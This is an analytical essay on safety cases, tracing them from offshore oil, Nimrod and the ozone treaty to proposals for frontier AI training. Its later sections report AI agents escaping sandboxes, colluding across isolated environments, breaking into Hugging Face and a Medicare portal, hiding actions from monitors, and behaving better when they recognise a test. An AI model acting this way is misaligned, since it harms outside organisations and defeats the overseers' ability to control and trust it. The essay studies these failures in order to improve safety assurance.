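Under the old system, an operator that complied with detailed regulations had largely done its duty, even if the regulations didn't cover a hazard that could destroy its platform. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified its major hazards and that workers could shelter from a fire and escape. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Cullen wanted the company to satisfy itself first and the regulator second. Human Factors 101's *A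 failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes a later report in which he described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

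Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers (*The Nimrod Review*, 2009). The people who wrote it generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. An earlier RAF inquiry had found, for example, that the safety case rated a fuel leak as improbable, meaning that it might happen to one aircraft in the life of the fleet, when the fleet had been averaging about 40 leaks a year.

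The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989. When engineers finished the safety case in 2005, the aircraft had been flying with all three for at most 16 years. Earlier incidents should also have been a warning. Similarly, miles driven before a software update may be weaker evidence of a driverless car's safety after the update.

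Haddon-Cave wrote that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the Nimrod (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He wanted future cases to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk, and written by the people who ran the system, not by contractors. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the old regime, including obscure language, audits that checked only the process, too little input from operators, and "prior assumptions of safety".

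He also proposed calling the documents "Risk Cases", so that their authors would start by looking for risks. According to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them. A new title might have reminded engineers what the document was for, but engineers who already believe an aircraft is safe can fill in a risk case as carelessly as a safety case.

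### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the task itself is the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety, and they can nearly always find some. For example, the maker of the mixer would probably test the switch 3,000 times before considering a visit to a bakery.

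The regulator may not correct this bias. In an exchange among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as worrying that regulators adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when they ought to be their adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why, if this bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on the same mailing list, makes a similar point from experience. It describes companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no systematic bias in how the assessors approached them.

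Ladkin's comparison is a good reason to doubt that safety cases are more prone to bias than other kinds of approval. It doesn't show that either is free of bias, and an assessor's colleagues may not notice a bias that they share. The later message did say that some rules encourage biased judgement, and gave the example of a standard with weak requirements for reusing old software on the grounds that it has been "proven in use". The Nimrod safety case relied on much the same idea.

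Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Looking for defeaters is a way to do this within a safety case, provided the person looking has an incentive to find them. The Nimrod safety case failed even though QinetiQ was its independent adviser, so formal independence isn't enough.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than others. Peter Wilkinson quotes the remark in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* and calls it a "bold statement". The difference in accident rates is weak evidence against safety cases. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous, and Britain required safety cases there because of a disaster, so the high accident rate may partly reflect the danger that led to the requirement.

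The Nimrod accident can be used to argue for or against safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little of it making the system safe. Haddon-Cave thought a better safety case would have saved the aircraft. Both could be right, since a bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people, but we can't judge from one accident whether the average safety case helps.

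In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for evidence that safety cases make systems safer. They found very little, though there was plenty of research on how to structure, review and even automatically generate safety cases. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development, but they think confirmation bias deserves to be taken seriously. All three work in the field, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the lack of evidence.

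Accident statistics can't easily show whether safety cases work, because the accidents that matter most are rare. Britain's offshore industry had one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in roughly its first twenty years and has had none since safety cases became law in 1992. If safety cases had made no difference, and such disasters came at random once in 20 years on average, the chance of 34 years without one would be about 18 per cent. If safety cases had halved the rate, it would be about 43 per cent. The record since 1992 is therefore only 2.3 times as likely if safety cases halved the rate as if they had no effect. Cullen also made 106 recommendations, so any improvement may be partly due to the others.

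The best argument for safety cases is that they let someone who disputes the safety of the mixer point to the step they disagree with, which a bare assurance of safety does not. This is a more modest claim than that safety cases reduce accidents. But a neat diagram can also make weak evidence look strong. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists published criticisms of safety cases, including that they poorly express how confident anyone should be in them.

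### Four arguments about AI

By 2024 researchers were proposing safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible explanations into four types. They considered catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

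| Argument | What the developer claims | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | The testers failed to bring out its full abilities |
| Control | Measures such as monitoring would stop it | It finds a gap in the measures |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but it wouldn't | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Deference | AI advisers that people trust judge it safe | The advisers have the same fault |

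Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to support, but the first that developers lose as systems improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers wrote a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer lists ways the model might help an attacker, turns each into a set of test tasks, and infers from the model's failures that it lacks the ability. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer with such a model has to rely on control or trustworthiness instead. The institute's researchers have also published a sketch of a control argument.

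Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published its own sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, and that a safety case would ideally conclude with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. It expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, which is hard to reconcile with Haddon-Cave's advice to keep them short. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy included an "affirmative case", in which the company would identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

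### What the older industries would object to

Feakins and colleagues, who come from engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. In a typical AI safety case, they say, developers treat a model as safe to release because they couldn't find anything wrong with it at the end. This is an argument from ignorance, though a better documented one. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that firing birds into a finished engine is one check among many.

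They would have a developer start much earlier. To stop a model from helping people make chemical or biological weapons, for example, the developer would first ask whether it could leave the dangerous material out of the training data. Some would probably remain, so the developer would train the model to refuse, and add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Somebody would then record the remaining risk and take responsibility for accepting it. The training may also have side effects, such as teaching the model to flatter its users, and that person has to accept those too.

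Lee and colleagues partly disagree, because they think the older methods assume things that aren't true of AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, while AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. When a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, leaving the company with a safety case for a system that no longer exists. There is also often no correct answer to test against. In one of their examples, a government uses AI to help evaluate tenders, and the natural comparison is with the human evaluators, who were never formally certified.

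Feakins and colleagues are right that developers should be able to defend their earlier decisions. But an engine designer knows fairly well what thicker fan blades will do, whereas an AI developer who filters the training data has to test the model to find out whether the filtering worked. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on testing than one for engines does, so it matters more how likely the tests are to find a danger. Showing that a system is "no worse than" what it replaces is reasonable when the system evaluates tenders, where mistakes are familiar and people can correct them, but it doesn't help with a system that could cause a catastrophe no human evaluator could cause.

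Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm seems infinite. They hope to avoid this difficulty with the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite gain in safety, so under that rule the developer could never stop reducing the risk unless somebody first set a finite limit.

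Feakins and colleagues also criticise a paper by Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a developer's training and culture matter only for AI systems with low capabilities. They think that the more capable a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it. The Nimrod case supports this view. None of Clymer and colleagues' four arguments is mainly about whether people will do their jobs, but the control argument fails if nobody responds to the monitor.

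### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that a safety case for AI is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

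The guidelines ask for evidence on three subjects: how training discourages bad behaviour, how well the company contains the model while it trains, and how well it monitors what the model does. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to answer it.
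3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run stops automatically.
5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company has a plan ready for pausing every run it affects.

The dissenting report answers Leveson directly, and better than most older safety cases did. Its weakness is that the dissenter works for the company that wants to train the model. Under the fifth step, a newly discovered defeater is a reason to stop until someone has answered it, so the burden of proof doesn't shift. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

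The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), but he doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, which, like a reactor's fault tree, leaves out any danger nobody thought of. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would keep a record of near misses.

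By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
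2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. The models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, somebody could detect the reasoning.

Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI keeps to this, an outsider will have more reason to trust a favourable report, because Apollo would also have published an unfavourable one.

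### Tests that a system can recognise

Apollo's second claim faces a problem that researchers call evaluation awareness. An AI system can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it otherwise would. The problem doesn't arise with a dough mixer, which responds the same way whether a tester or a baker lifts the guard.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training could stop models from acting covertly, for instance by lying about what they had done. The researchers trained models to reason about written principles before acting. The rate of covert actions across the tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in one model, o3. Feakins and colleagues cite the result as an example of reducing a risk that a developer can't remove entirely.

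But the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning to make a model less aware of being tested, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten, always behaves well in those, and acts covertly in 4 per cent of the rest. Its measured rate of covert action will be 0.4 per cent, but its rate outside the tests could be ten times as high.

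This can greatly reduce a test's detection power. The good product test described earlier cut a 10 per cent probability of harm to about 1.2 per cent when it found nothing. If dangerous models recognised an equally good test 80 per cent of the time and then behaved safely, it would detect only 18 per cent of them, and a clean result would cut the same 10 per cent only to nearly 9. Running more tests of the same kind may not help much, since models could recognise them all from the same clues.

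In response, OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track how often a model recognises tests and to set levels at which they will block a run. The guidelines also say that automatic graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it without changing its behaviour. The developer would then lose the best sign that the model had recognised a test, and Apollo's fourth claim depends on that sign.

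Evidence from ordinary use is valuable here because real work gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested. But a model that would misbehave only when the stakes were high might do routine office work faultlessly for months, much as the shuttle's O-rings held in warm weather before failing in the cold.

### When the container leaks

Developers can partly protect themselves against misleading tests by running a model inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. The safety argument depends on the sandbox containing the model. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

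METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

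A safety case for that evaluation would have needed at least two claims about isolation, that the agents couldn't reach outside systems and that they couldn't reach each other. Both turned out to be false. The second is easy to leave out because testing one agent alone seems to cover it. Evidence that single agents stayed in their sandboxes is weak evidence about 1,200 agents that share what they learn, because the group is a different system. The motive METR described also matters. An argument that the agents had no reason to attack anyone could have looked convincing, because their task didn't put them in conflict with Hugging Face.

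OpenAI then tightened its network restrictions and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the staff responsible can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these targets, the activity could continue for about an hour, compared with days for the July attack, but software can do a lot in an hour. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

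In September an agent in training got past the new restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. The consequences were far smaller than in July, but the same kind of barrier had failed again after OpenAI had strengthened it. In November OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now trains them without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet and contact agents they shouldn't be able to contact. These exercises test the defeater directly, but they are less informative if a model that wanted to escape would hold back during them.

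OpenAI's main answer is to use several layers of protection, so that others can help when one fails. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose that good training, the sandbox and the monitor each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a million. But a sufficiently capable model might recognise the tests of its training, escape the sandbox and avoid alarming the monitor. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that the model is that capable, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 200, and lowering each layer's separate failure rate would hardly change it.

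On these numbers, a developer would gain more from finding out how capable the model is than from perfecting any one layer. The latest proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, is consistent with this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, says developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

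OpenAI favours setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

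## Whether the risk will in fact be managed

A safety case can show that a safeguard would work if people used it, but not that they will use it. Fukushima's operator had about three years' warning that a tsunami could flood the plant but did not move the backup generators to higher ground, which would have been ordinary engineering.

People will control a danger only if four conditions hold:

1. Somebody notices the danger.
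2. A remedy exists.
3. There is enough time to apply it.
4. The people who can apply it have reason to do so.

Each condition needs its own evidence. Suppose the dam above the town starts to leak through its foundation. Inspection records indicate whether anyone would spot the leak. The drawings show that sluices could empty the reservoir in 30 days, but that helps only if the leak takes longer than that to undermine the wall. If the operator sells the water, draining the reservoir would cost it a year's income, so its accounts and the penalties for waiting are the best guide to whether it would open the sluices.

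If each of the four conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A perfect remedy would raise that only to 51 per cent. The 41 per cent figure is too low when people get more than one chance, as they usually do with a harmful pesticide but may not with a catastrophe. With three independent chances, they would succeed at least once about 79 per cent of the time.

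### The ozone layer

All four conditions held, some narrowly, when governments saved the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Companies had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in fridges since the 1930s, and later in aerosol cans and foam, because the chemicals don't burn and are hardly toxic. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

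A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the CFCs would go. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone without being used up:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2, \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

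One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their prediction |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol cans |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| 1987 | 24 countries sign the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
| 1996 | Rich countries stop nearly all production, under tighter terms agreed in 1990 and 1992 |
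| 2010 | Developing countries reach their own deadline |
| About 2066 | Antarctic ozone should be back at its 1980 level |

Scientists noticed the ozone hole because the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at the same station since the 1950s. By 1984 the layer there was about a third thinner in October than it used to be. Scientists had expected only slow thinning. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were slower to report them.

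The development of CFC substitutes depended partly on regulation. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s and gave up around 1980, when new restrictions seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if there was a market. Someone who asked in 1982 whether substitutes existed would have got a discouraging answer, mainly because nobody was paying for them.

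There was barely enough time, since CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if industry had happened to choose bromine compounds, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and all year round by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

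The people in charge also had reason to act. American officials calculated that the cuts were worthwhile even if no other country joined, because they would prevent so many skin cancers. The treaty barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund later paid developing countries to switch. DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes. Even so, in early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

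Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists were still flying research aircraft into the hole to test this, and two weeks later they announced that chlorine was the cause. Monitoring continued after the treaty was signed. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

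The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments can control a global danger, but weak evidence about how often they do, because people choose it as an example for having worked. Governments also signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global carbon dioxide emissions are far higher now than then. Scientists had noticed the danger of climate change too, but fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, and a few companies couldn't solve the problem by selling a different product.

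### Acting before the evidence arrives

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive because people and businesses rely on the technology. In the 1920s, carmakers could have chosen a petrol additive other than lead. By the 1970s, refineries and millions of engines depended on lead, and the United States took more than twenty years to remove it from petrol for road vehicles.

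Suppose removing a new technology would cost £1 million today and £100 million in ten years, and nobody will know until then whether it is harmful. Counting only the cost of removal, it is cheaper on average to act now if the chance that the technology is harmful is above 1 per cent. But that rule would also remove many harmless technologies and lose their benefits. Collingridge instead advised keeping a technology cheap to change, for example by avoiding dependence on a single supplier or design. If this cut the later cost to £5 million, waiting would be cheaper on average unless the chance of harm was above 20 per cent.

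CFCs were in millions of fridges by the 1980s and were still replaced, so the dilemma doesn't always hold. But they were unusually easy to replace for an entrenched chemical, because a fridge works much the same way with a different coolant.

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a related problem called the evidence dilemma. AI can improve so quickly that governments have to decide how to respond to a risk before there is much evidence about it. Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm.

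Collingridge was mostly worried about dependence, which can take decades to build. The evidence dilemma is about speed, and it could arise with a system that nobody depends on yet. The second report, in February 2026, added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, so regulations can become hard to change too. It also found that developers could rely less on pre-release tests than before, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

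Agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger which measure saves time, because nobody has to start negotiating when the evidence arrives. A developer might promise, for example, to stop training if a model passes a certain test and the safeguards for such a model aren't ready. But the developer still has to keep the promise when keeping it is expensive.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

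An operator with every reason to prevent an accident may still not understand what is happening in time to stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that small failures combine in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anybody can step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

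Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument suggested there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were saving the reactor. Perrow thought a dam, by contrast, is tightly coupled but not very complex, because the water moves fast but behaves as engineers expect.

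Organisations handle complexity best by letting people on the spot improvise, but they handle tight coupling best by drilling people to follow orders instantly. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do both: air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier's officers normally give orders by rank, but during flight operations even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, and several people watch each critical step. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who extended this research, describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent airborne aircraft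 to land ashore and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched the archives for near misses and found many, although the weapons had looked like an easy case for the Berkeley group because nobody had ever detonated one by accident. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

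Some near misses came from the safety measures themselves. The air force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the radar. The ordinary explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

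Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He also found that commanders often learned little from near misses, because the people involved had reason to hide them or present them as proof that the safeguards had worked. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation guarantees safety.

The absence of an accidental war hardly favours either theory, since both allow for a few decades without one. The near misses favour Perrow's theory, but only moderately, because a reliable organisation would have some too, and somebody stopped the fighters on the runway. Perrow's theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents happen.

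Carrier crews land aircraft thousands of times a year and can learn from small mistakes. AI companies have less chance to become reliable this way because they replace their systems every few months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been sharing messages across sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated, much like the unplanned interactions Perrow described.

### The case that there will be time

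Narayanan and Kapoor make the best argument that institutions will have time to adapt to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it. Better AI methods can arrive quickly, but the later stages are slow. Factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years, until their owners rebuilt them around many small motors instead of one large steam engine.

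Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill people. One of their examples is a tool meant to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Experiences like that make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest effects to take decades. They think people can keep control of AI much as they do with other technologies, through audits, monitoring, liability and limits on what a system may do.

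If they are right, there will be time to apply a remedy, and companies will have reason to do so, because customers avoid products they can't control. Driverless cars fit this account. Cruise, an American operator, lost its permit to run driverless taxis in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the taxi business. Waymo, which had a better record, expanded. The sepsis tool fits less well, because hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders published the disappointing results.

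The strongest reply is that an AI system can do harm before anybody buys it. A developer can run a new model inside the company as soon as it is trained, without waiting for a hospital to approve it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. Developers can also use AI to build the next AI. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that evaluators at METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They believed help from AI was much of the reason.

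Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, correctly as of 2026, that the damage has been small and companies and governments have responded to it, as people do with a normal technology. But their evidence about factories and hospitals is about how quickly customers change, so it supports confidence about jobs or medical errors much more than confidence about a danger that starts inside a developer's own computers.

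### Promises and pauses at AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every developer followed the same rule, nobody would stop in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

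The companies have since behaved better than that rule would suggest. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had safety concerns.

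Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes this part of the announcement, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

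These decisions are stronger evidence the more a company gives up, since a company that cared only about its reputation might also pause for a few days. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Six weeks is a larger sacrifice. It is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence, because OpenAI gave up sales of a model it had already built.

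Suppose a company that puts safety first has an 80 per cent chance of shelving such a model, and a company that mainly wants to look responsible has a 40 per cent chance. If a company shelves the model, someone who had thought both descriptions equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 50 to 67 per cent. That is a real change, but it doesn't settle what the company would do next time.

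Outsiders also have trouble checking a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that some delay occurred because, it says, the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This might mean that investors reward caution, which would give companies a reason to be cautious, but the newsletter notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

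A six-week delay also gives less time than it seems to. If METR's estimate applied to everything Anthropic does, progress that took twelve months a year ago would now take six, or about seven and a half with the delay.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would discover it was wrong and then stop. The complaint is fair, because a six-week pause is evidence only about pauses of roughly that length. Nobody has yet seen what a leading company does when safety would require giving up its business for several years.

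During the September pause, OpenAI also had teams of agents attack its strengthened defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Finding so many flaws shows that the search can detect some of them, but it also suggests that more remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

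### Three months to reach the Prime Minister's office

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It failed, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

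| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
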